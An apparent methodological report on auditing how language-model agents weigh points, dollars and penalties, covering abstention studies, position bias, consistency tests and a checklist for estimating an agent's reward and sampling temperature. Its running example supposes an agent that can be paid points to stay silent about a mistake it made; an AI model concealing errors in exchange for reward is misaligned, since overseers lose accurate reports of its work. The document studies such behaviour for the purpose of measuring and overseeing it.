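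On 1,319 maths word problems, the models almost never abstained, even as the penalty for a wrong answer grew, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. With a penalty of 100 points, a model that answers everything and gets 96% right loses about 3 points per question on average. On medical exam questions, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 responses, although between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong.

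The penalty had a clearer effect on harder questions. On 448 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100 points, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 2% to 11%. At least some of the models could therefore take the penalty into account. But they still answered far too often, since the 100-point penalty requires 99% certainty and the models' accuracy without a penalty ranged from 24% to 74%.

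Overconfidence could explain much of this. A model with unwarranted 99.5% confidence in its answer to every medical question should answer them all, even with a penalty of 100 points. But overconfidence doesn't explain one response that Mohamadi and colleagues quote, in which DeepSeek-V3, faced with a 5-point penalty, called a problem ambiguous, wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", and then gave a wrong answer. A single selected example can't show how often this happens.

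Moon summarises other studies that found a partial response or almost none. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. The models chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

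Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty. Yet applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved their scores, so their confidence contained useful information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

Neither Moon nor Mohamadi and colleagues tested the frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models tend to calculate average payoffs in gambles, which might help them follow a scoring rule. But in a quiz, models also have to estimate the probability that their answer is right, while in a gamble they are given the probabilities.

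### Training models to read the threshold

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to teach Qwen3-14B to follow the stated threshold by reinforcement learning. The training prompts used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the tests used 65% and 85%. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of trivia questions the model answered fell by 2.03 percentage points. It fell by 2.23 points in a control where the prompts varied in the same way but the training reward always used 75%. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that tying the reward to the stated threshold made the model more responsive to it.

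The training method may have kept the threshold from affecting what the model learned. The method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the others. If every response attempts an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. The threshold affects the comparison only when some responses answer and others abstain. Terven and colleagues describe this as a difficulty with the method but do not claim it is a proven cause of their results.

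They had more success with a separate selector, which estimated how likely each answer was to be right and released it only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. On the trivia questions, it released more answers than a simpler filter and made fewer errors, but on a second dataset it scored worse than always abstaining. Even a successful selector wouldn't show that the model values points, because the selector applies the threshold outside the model.

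Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on maths problems, with penalties of 0 to 10 points for mistakes stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range. Among separate models, each trained with one fixed penalty, the abstention rate differed by 34 percentage points. Teaching a model to respond to a penalty stated in the prompt is evidently harder than training it on one fixed penalty.

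Even when training makes a model respond to the stated threshold, the response may depend on the prompt's exact wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%. Another version, trained once on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

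### Responding to the wording or to the size

Moon's 12 checkpoints responded to the presence of a scoring rule but hardly at all to the numbers in it. With the abstention line in every prompt, adding the 75% rule raised abstention from 54% to 91%, and the 50% and 90% rules raised it by almost the same amount. An auditor who tested only the 75% rule could easily mistake the increase for evidence that the models were weighing the points. Moon also interprets a study by Zong and colleagues (2026) as suggesting that whether abstaining earns a reward matters more than how large the reward is.

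The same confusion can arise when an auditor offers points for staying silent about a mistake. If Δ is again the reward gap between reporting and silence, and g is the amount that any offer adds to silence, whatever its size, the log-odds of reporting when silence earns m points are

(Δ − g − κm) / τ

Suppose these log-odds are 2.0 without an offer and 1.0 when silence earns 5 points. An auditor who attributes the whole drop to the number of points will calculate a slope of 0.2 per point and expect the agent to become indifferent at 10 points. But if the agent is responding only to the offer's wording, κ is zero and the log-odds will stay at 1.0 whether silence earns 10 points or 1,000.

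Comparing two amounts in otherwise identical prompts removes g, the effect of the wording, from the estimate of the slope. If the log-odds are 1.0 at 5 points and 0.5 at 10 points, the slope is only 0.1 per point, and the agent becomes indifferent at 15 points. But 15 points understates how much the agent values reporting over silence, because the wording still affects where the agent becomes indifferent. Without that effect, the agent would become indifferent at 20 points.

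## Testing a reference option before relying on it

An auditor can learn a lot about a reference option before using it to measure anything. Some tests need only a few hundred short prompts, while others require training a model or writing realistic scenarios. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work and drop any reference option that fails.

### More should be better than less

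The auditor first offers pairs of payoffs that differ only in amount and checks that the agent takes the larger one more often. If the agent doesn't, the slope is zero or negative, and the auditor can't calculate a temperature from it. The pairs should include every kind of number the audit will use, because fractions and penalties may have confused some models in the prisoner's dilemma.

All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster studied passed a version of this test. After position bias was averaged out, each model gave the higher probability to one investment whenever it had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the other. But a model that passes when it only has to compare amounts can still ignore an amount that is one part of a larger decision.

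Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, found this in two of the six models they tested. Their method comes from stated-preference economics, which asks people how they would vote or choose in order to estimate the value of things that nobody buys or sells. Their prompts reproduced a published survey about cleaner rivers and lakes. Each model advised a household with a stated income on whether to vote for a policy that would raise the household's taxes by between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. The share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises.

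| | Votes at a household income of $75,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes in all 600 first-round votes, whatever the tax |
| GPT-4o mini | Still 87% yes at $3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | Yes at almost any tax for the household's own watershed, but fewer as the tax rises for a distant one |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Falls to 8% yes at $3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Falls to 0% yes at $3,000 |

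The auditor should therefore run this test twice, once with only points at stake and once with the points attached to the choice under study. A tendency to answer "yes" could also produce a flat curve. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" first, and acknowledge that swapping the answers might change the results for the models that nearly always voted yes.

When a reference option is described in words, one outcome can be "more" than another by containing it. For example, improving a whole region should be worth at least as much as improving one watershed inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the watershed in five of the eight comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score. The two newest models valued the region at least as much in all of their scored comparisons.

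### Order and labels should move only the intercept

The auditor next shows each pair in both orders, swaps the labels A and B separately, and fits a curve to each arrangement. The curves may be shifted left or right, but their slopes should match. If the slopes differ by more than sampling error, no single temperature describes the agent. Pairs with equal payoffs directly measure the agent's lean toward a position or label.

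A lean measured this way may not apply to other pairs. Buchanan and Foster offered models a choice between two copies of the same investment, and Qwen 3 14B favoured the first by more than 7 in log-odds, judging by its average score. Across the pairs they used to measure its attitude to risk, the lean averaged only 1.4. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by 0.3 in one set of pairs and the second by 1.0 in another, although both sets came from the same grid of investments.

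Averaging over the two orders still removes a lean that varies between pairs, as long as the auditor averages each pair separately and the lean is the same in both orders.

The bias affects hard choices the most. Across seven open-weight models, position determined the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one investment was plainly better, in 14% of those between higher return and lower risk, and in 42% of those between investments that the model valued about equally. The bias is therefore largest near the indifference point that an auditor is trying to find.

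Letting the model reason first may make the bias worse. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in three of them, from 0.2 to 2.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.4 to 1.5 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.7 to 2.1 for Gemma 2 9B. The fourth, Qwen 3 8B, switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. An auditor who changes the prompt to ask for reasoning therefore has to measure the bias again.

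### Shifted and multiplied payoffs should behave as predicted

If the mapping is a straight line, adding 100 points to both payoffs leaves the log-odds unchanged, and doubling both payoffs doubles the log-odds. If either prediction fails, the mapping is not a straight line, and the auditor can't claim that a temperature measured at one level of payoffs holds at another. If an agent never errs at any scale, as is often the case with newer models, the auditor should record the result as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

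The slope should also be the same whichever pairs the auditor uses to estimate it. Buchanan and Foster estimated each open-weight model's slope, in log-odds per percentage point of expected return, from two sets of pairs. They chose one set to differ widely in return and risk and drew the other at random. The random set gave a steeper slope for all seven models, by 7% to 47%. One explanation is that log-odds grow less than proportionally when the differences are large, which their straight-line fit would miss.

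Three further checks use the same kind of data. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. This held in 86% of the relevant triples for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in more than 95% for each of the other eleven models.

The second check is for continuity. Buchanan and Foster compared a fixed investment with a series of others ranging gradually from worse to better, and looked for a point where each model's preference reversed. All twelve models had one, so an indifference point exists. However, a model that switches in a single step also passes, so the result doesn't establish that anyone could measure a slope around that point.

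The third check is whether the odds between two options stay the same when an option plainly worse than both is added. No model fully passed. Buchanan and Foster score the check from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds don't change. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6.

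Llama's high score is less impressive than it looks because its slope is so flat that a small shift in log-odds corresponds to a large change in expected return. By a rough conversion, the third option disturbs Llama's choices as much as a change of 4 percentage points in expected return would, compared with 2 points or somewhat more for Gemma. Before comparing models, auditors should therefore divide such shifts by the slope to convert them to the units of the reference option.

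### Two references should agree

Suppose an agent is indifferent between $1 and 5 points, and would stay silent about a mistake for $1. It should then also stay silent for 5 points:

(points per dollar) × (dollars for silence) = points for silence

With κ_p for the operative reward of a point, κ_d for that of a dollar, and Δ again for the reward gap between reporting and silence, this is

(κ_d/κ_p) · (Δ/κ_d) = Δ/κ_p

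The value of a dollar cancels, so the auditor can compare the two sides without knowing any of these quantities.

The test can reveal that the agent is responding to something about one reference other than its amount. Suppose Δ is 2, a point is worth 0.4 and a dollar is worth 2. If money for silence looks like a bribe, and this makes silence less attractive by 0.8, the agent requires $1.40 to stay silent. At 5 points per dollar, that converts to 7 points, although the agent would accept 5 points directly. At least one of the two amounts therefore doesn't measure only how much the agent cares about reporting. If points looked equally like a bribe, the direct and converted amounts would both be 7 points, and the agent would pass the test.

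The slopes provide a second comparison without further testing. If a dollar is worth 5 points, the slope in dollars-only choices should be five times the slope in points-only choices. If it is only two and a half times, the agent is twice as random about money as about points, and the auditor can't assume that the same temperature applies to both.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) reported the closest published test in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences and asked for the most that the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much one offer's price would have to change to leave the user indifferent between two offers. If the user would pay at most $500 for one flight and $400 for another, and both cost $300, then raising the price of the better one by $100 should make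 them equally attractive.

The researchers gave every item its own value, chosen to fit all the answers as closely as possible, and assumed only that each dollar of price lowers an offer's value by a dollar. No model's answers fitted a single set of values. The researchers asked each question 15 times, so random variation between answers explains little of the remaining mismatch.

| | Error left after the best fit, hotels | Two kinds of question disagree | Direct answer disagrees with the sum of two steps |
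|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% of the price | 85% of comparisons | 69% of comparisons |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19% | 77% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 83% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23% | 65% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 88% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 45% | 42% | 6% |

The errors for flights and apartments were much smaller, between 2% and 6% of the price. The last column compares a direct answer about two offers with the total from going through an offer in between. In a small supplementary test with longer chains, the average error was larger for chains of 8 or 16 steps than for chains of 2, which is a reason to link two references directly.

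Some disagreements would change a decision. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Qwen has the fewest detected disagreements but the largest remaining error, probably because its answers varied so much that disagreements were hard to detect. An auditor who counts only significant differences would rank it the most consistent model. A better test sets the largest acceptable disagreement in advance, say 20% of the price, and requires the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit.

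Ford and colleagues asked models to state amounts, and prices inferred from choices might agree better. But stated amounts can differ widely from choices, as the water-quality survey shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year when asked for the highest tax worth paying, yet it accepted $3,000 in every vote, even though the household's income was lower. Letting it reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8. Alexander and Kling conclude that the two formats disagree most for the models whose votes barely responded to the tax. Both references therefore need the same format, and the auditor should repeat the test if the format changes.

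### Why passing these tests is not enough

When only amounts are at stake, a model that treats choices about points as arithmetic problems can pass every test so far, even if points have no value to it. If the prompt implies an exchange rate, the model can even make the results from two references agree by multiplying correctly. Passing these tests is therefore necessary for a reference option to be usable, but not sufficient.

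Alexander and Kling reach the same conclusion about their own tests. A model might simply recommend paying a fixed share of income, reduced for distant rivers, and its answers would look as if it had weighed each policy carefully. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test of economic theory that the researchers could score. Yet at a household income of $75,000, Claude valued the improvements at about four times the average human valuation, and GPT at about six times.

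### Changing the sampling temperature

For one-token answers, the slope multiplied by the sampling temperature T should stay constant as T changes. Buchanan and Foster suggest checking this by repeating their estimates at several settings, but they report no results from such a check.

This relation follows from the way the software generates text, so it holds whatever the model values. If the test fails, the set-up is probably at fault, and the sampled answers can't be treated as direct evidence of the model's log-odds. The model may be doing hidden reasoning before it answers, or the provider may be ignoring the setting. The software may also be discarding unlikely tokens. When top-p, a common option, is set to 0.9, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 90%. A model that gives A a probability of 95% then answers A every time,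 and the slope looks infinite.

The auditor can use the same setting to rehearse the whole audit with a known answer. Raising T from 1 to 2 doubles τ without changing what the agent values. A colleague who doesn't know about the change should find that the slope has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 and the log-odds for reporting from 2.0 to 1.0. The colleague should then conclude that only the temperature has changed.

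A second rehearsal should change only the value of reporting, for example by replacing a serious mistake in the scenario with a trivial one. The log-odds of reporting should then fall, while the slope in points-only choices stays at 0.4. If the colleague can't tell the two rehearsals apart, the audit can't diagnose a real update either. Success shows that the arithmetic and sample size are adequate, but neither rehearsal does anything to change the value of a point, so it stays constant in both.

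### Recovering a reward that training put there

The most direct test would be to train a model with a known reward for points, then ask an analyst who doesn't know the reward to estimate it from the model's choices. If the estimate were wrong, the method would have failed under favourable conditions, and nobody should rely on its estimates of operative reward.

No published study appears to have done this. Buchanan and Foster came closest when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose investments according to a formula:

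utility = μ − β · (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β sets how much the model dislikes risk. They adjusted the model's weights until the gap between its scores for A and B matched the difference in utility multiplied by a chosen scale. They then estimated the scale and β from pairs of investments that had not appeared in training.

For intended scales of 1, 2 and 4, the estimated scales were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. The estimates of β were 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. By the standard errors Buchanan and Foster report, one target is more than four standard errors from its estimate and the other about three and a half, which contradicts their statement that both lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The errors, 13% and 1%, are still small for most purposes.

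This was an easier problem than an auditor faces. The training also penalised any preference for a position, which ordinary models have. More importantly, the scale that the researchers chose was the slope, in log-odds per unit of utility. The estimates show that the procedure measures a slope accurately, but not how to divide that slope into the value of a unit and the temperature, because the training never set the two separately.

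The steeper models also had less stable odds. Their stability score fell from 0.95 to 0.50 as the scale rose from 1 to 4. Part of this drop is automatic, because a steeper slope makes any disturbance larger in log-odds. But by a rough calculation, the disturbance nearly tripled even relative to the slope.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each pair of outcomes, training pushed the model's probability of answering A towards a specified probability p. That fixes the log-odds at log(p/(1 − p)) but, again, does not determine how much of their size comes from the temperature.

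Reinforcement learning could set the two parts separately. Many training methods maximise the expected reward minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. (The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) If a point earns κ units of reward, the best possible result of this training has log-odds of

starting log-odds + κ · (m₁ − m₂) / λ

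so λ plays the part of the temperature. An experimenter could train one copy of a model with λ doubled, another with the reward for reporting halved, and a third with the reward for points halved. An analyst would then have to say what had changed in each. The third copy matters most, because the method relies on the value of a point staying the same, and here it doesn't. Any other reference options in the audit should reveal the problem.

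Training often stops short of the best possible result, so the experimenter would first have to confirm from the token probabilities that each copy had learned what it was meant to. Training the copies need not take prohibitively long, since Buchanan and Foster's two selected models took 0.9 and 2.5 hours, although reinforcement learning would probably take longer. A good result would validate the procedure, but it would not show that a different model that was never rewarded for points values them.

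### Predicting choices that mention no payoff

An estimate in points should also predict what the agent does when no points are on offer. Suppose the auditor finds that the agent would give up 5 points to correct a mistake in a report and 2 points to double-check a table, compared in each case with doing nothing. If the slope is 0.4 per point, the log-odds of choosing the correction over the double-check should be

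0.4 · (5 − 2) = 1.2

The agent should therefore choose the correction 77% of the time when it has time for only one of them and the prompt mentions no points. The auditor should write down this prediction before collecting the choices.

A model that only compares numbers will usually fail this test. It never errs in points-only choices, so its slope appears nearly infinite and the method predicts near-certain choices in other decisions too. If it then chooses the correction 77% of the time, points don't affect that decision on the scale that the points-only choices implied. An agent that reacts to any offer, whatever its size, also fails, because the offer itself distorts the estimates of how many points other things are worth to it. If an agent fails, its points-only slope can't be used to measure how much it cares about anything else.

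A pass would be good evidence that the agent weighs points against other things and that one temperature governs both. The auditor still couldn't tell from a pass what a point is worth in operative reward. The prediction multiplies the measured slope, κ/τ, by the measured value in points, Δ/κ, so κ cancels and leaves Δ/τ. The prediction would therefore be right for any κ, as long as κ is the same in both measurements.

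The new choices should look like the agent's ordinary work, because numbers can have more influence in a bare numerical game. This happened when Moon removed the questions from a quiz and left only the probabilities. The new choices should also differ from those used in fitting. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted new choices of the same kind, but not the quality of the models' work. The models did no better work for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

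That experiment measured effort, and no published study appears to have used an option's value in points to predict choices that don't involve points. Economists who study stated preferences run a similar check by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Alexander and Kling left this check out because a model never pays anything, and they suggest comparing a model's answers with its actions as an agent instead.

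### Repeating the tests at every audit

An update that changes the agent may also change how it treats points, so the auditor should then rerun every test that the claim depends on, with the same prompts, option order and sampling settings. Running each audit twice on the same model also helps, because the difference between the two runs shows how much change to expect by chance. This requires a fixed version of the model. Alexander and Kling could access their two newest models only under undated names, so a later run might have used a different model without their knowledge.

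With several kinds of option, the auditor can also test whether a change in temperature alone could explain the difference between two audits. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, Swait and Louviere (1993) developed such a test for market researchers comparing softmax models fitted to different sets of choices. They noted that the unit of utility in these models is inversely related to the amount of random error, which is another form of the scale ambiguity.

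A change in temperature multiplies every coefficient by the same number. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes this as a pure scale effect. The table shows invented coefficients for an agent that earns points, makes a user wait and decides whether to report mistakes.

| | Per point | Per minute of waiting | Reporting over silence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 0.40 | −0.20 | 2.0 | |
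| Later audit | 0.20 | −0.10 | 1.0 | Everything in proportion |
| Later audit | 0.20 | −0.20 | 2.0 | Only points |
| Later audit | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.0 | Only reporting |

The auditor fits the two audits separately, which takes six coefficients, and then fits them together, assuming that the later coefficients are the first ones multiplied by a single number. The joint fit needs four numbers, three coefficients and the multiplier. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the result is above 5.99, the auditor rejects the single multiplier at the 5% level, and a change in temperature can't be the whole explanation. If the single multiplier isn't rejected, the auditor can test whether it equals 1, using one degree of freedom and a threshold of 3.84.

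The test cannot detect anything if points are the only option, because one slope is always a multiple of another. With other options included, it can detect a change in the value of a point, which is the failure that most threatens the method. If only the coefficient for points changes, the auditor should stop using points to compare these two audits.

A single multiplier doesn't prove that the temperature changed, because the agent may instead care proportionally less about everything. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a related warning from Hess and Rose (2012) that even a model that allows for differences in both scale and preferences may be unable to separate them. With few choices, the test will also often fail to reject a single multiplier that is wrong.

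### Reporting a range

An auditor who has only bounds on κ should report the temperature as a range. Since τ = κ/b, a slope of 0.4 per point and a κ between 0.1 and 0.5 give a temperature between 0.25 and 1.25 units of operative reward. Sampling error widens the range. If the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.3 to 0.5, the temperature could be from 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. The report should give both ranges, because more trials would reduce the uncertainty about the slope but not about κ. The bounds on κ have to come from something other than the choices, such as a reward that the experimenter set in training.

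Comparing audits requires bounds only on how much κ changed. The factor by which temperature changed is the first slope divided by the later one, multiplied by the factor by which κ changed. The table is based on the assumption that a point is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 times as much at the later audit as at the first.

| Slope at the two audits | Change in temperature if κ is constant | Change in temperature allowing for κ | What the auditor can claim |
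|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, then 0.20 | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.5 times | Temperature rose |
| 0.40, then 0.35 | 1.14 times | 0.91 to 1.43 times | Direction unknown |
| 0.40, then 0.40 | No change | 0.8 to 1.25 times | Any change was at most 25% |

In the first row, if the log-odds for reporting also halved, the reward gap between reporting and silence is between 0.8 and 1.25 times its earlier size. The auditor can conclude that temperature rose, but not whether the agent came to care slightly more or slightly less about reporting.

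It also helps to report how far κ would have to move to overturn the conclusion. If the slope halves, for example, the temperature could have stayed the same only if a point lost half its value. Readers who think the update could have caused that loss can then reject the conclusion without redoing the analysis.

A range of 0.8 to 1.25 may be too narrow. Buchanan and Foster asked for the same choices in three wordings, and for each of the seven open-weight models, the steepest slope was 1.2 to 1.9 times the shallowest. The weights and sampling temperature were the same throughout. Asking for reasoning first had a larger effect on some models and made Llama 3.1 8B's slope almost five times as steep. If rewording a prompt can nearly double the slope, an auditor needs a reason to believe that a model update changed the value of a point by less.

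### Checklist

Before the first audit, the auditor should decide how large a discrepancy counts as a failure in each row.

| Check | Failure | What the failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Offer more against less, alone and within the choice under study | Slope is zero or negative | Any temperature or price from this reference |
| Swap order and labels, and include equal payoffs | Slopes differ between arrangements | A single temperature for all arrangements |
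| Add a constant to the payoffs, then multiply them | Log-odds change after adding, or don't grow in proportion | A straight-line mapping, and estimates carried to other payoff levels |
| Price the target in points directly and by way of dollars | The two prices disagree | Treating both prices as clean measures of the target's value |
| Change the sampling temperature for one-token answers | Slope × T is not constant | Reading the model's log-odds directly from sampled answers |
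| Train a model with known rewards and hide them from the analyst | The analyst recovers the wrong reward or the wrong change | Relying on the method to measure operative reward |
| Predict choices that mention no payoff | Actual choices differ from the predictions | Using the points-only slope outside points-only choices |
| Repeat everything at each audit and test for a single multiplier | An earlier pass becomes a failure, or the coefficients change out of proportion | Explaining the difference between audits by temperature alone |
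| State the bounds on κ, or on its change | The range includes both a rise and a fall in temperature | Any claim about the direction of the change |
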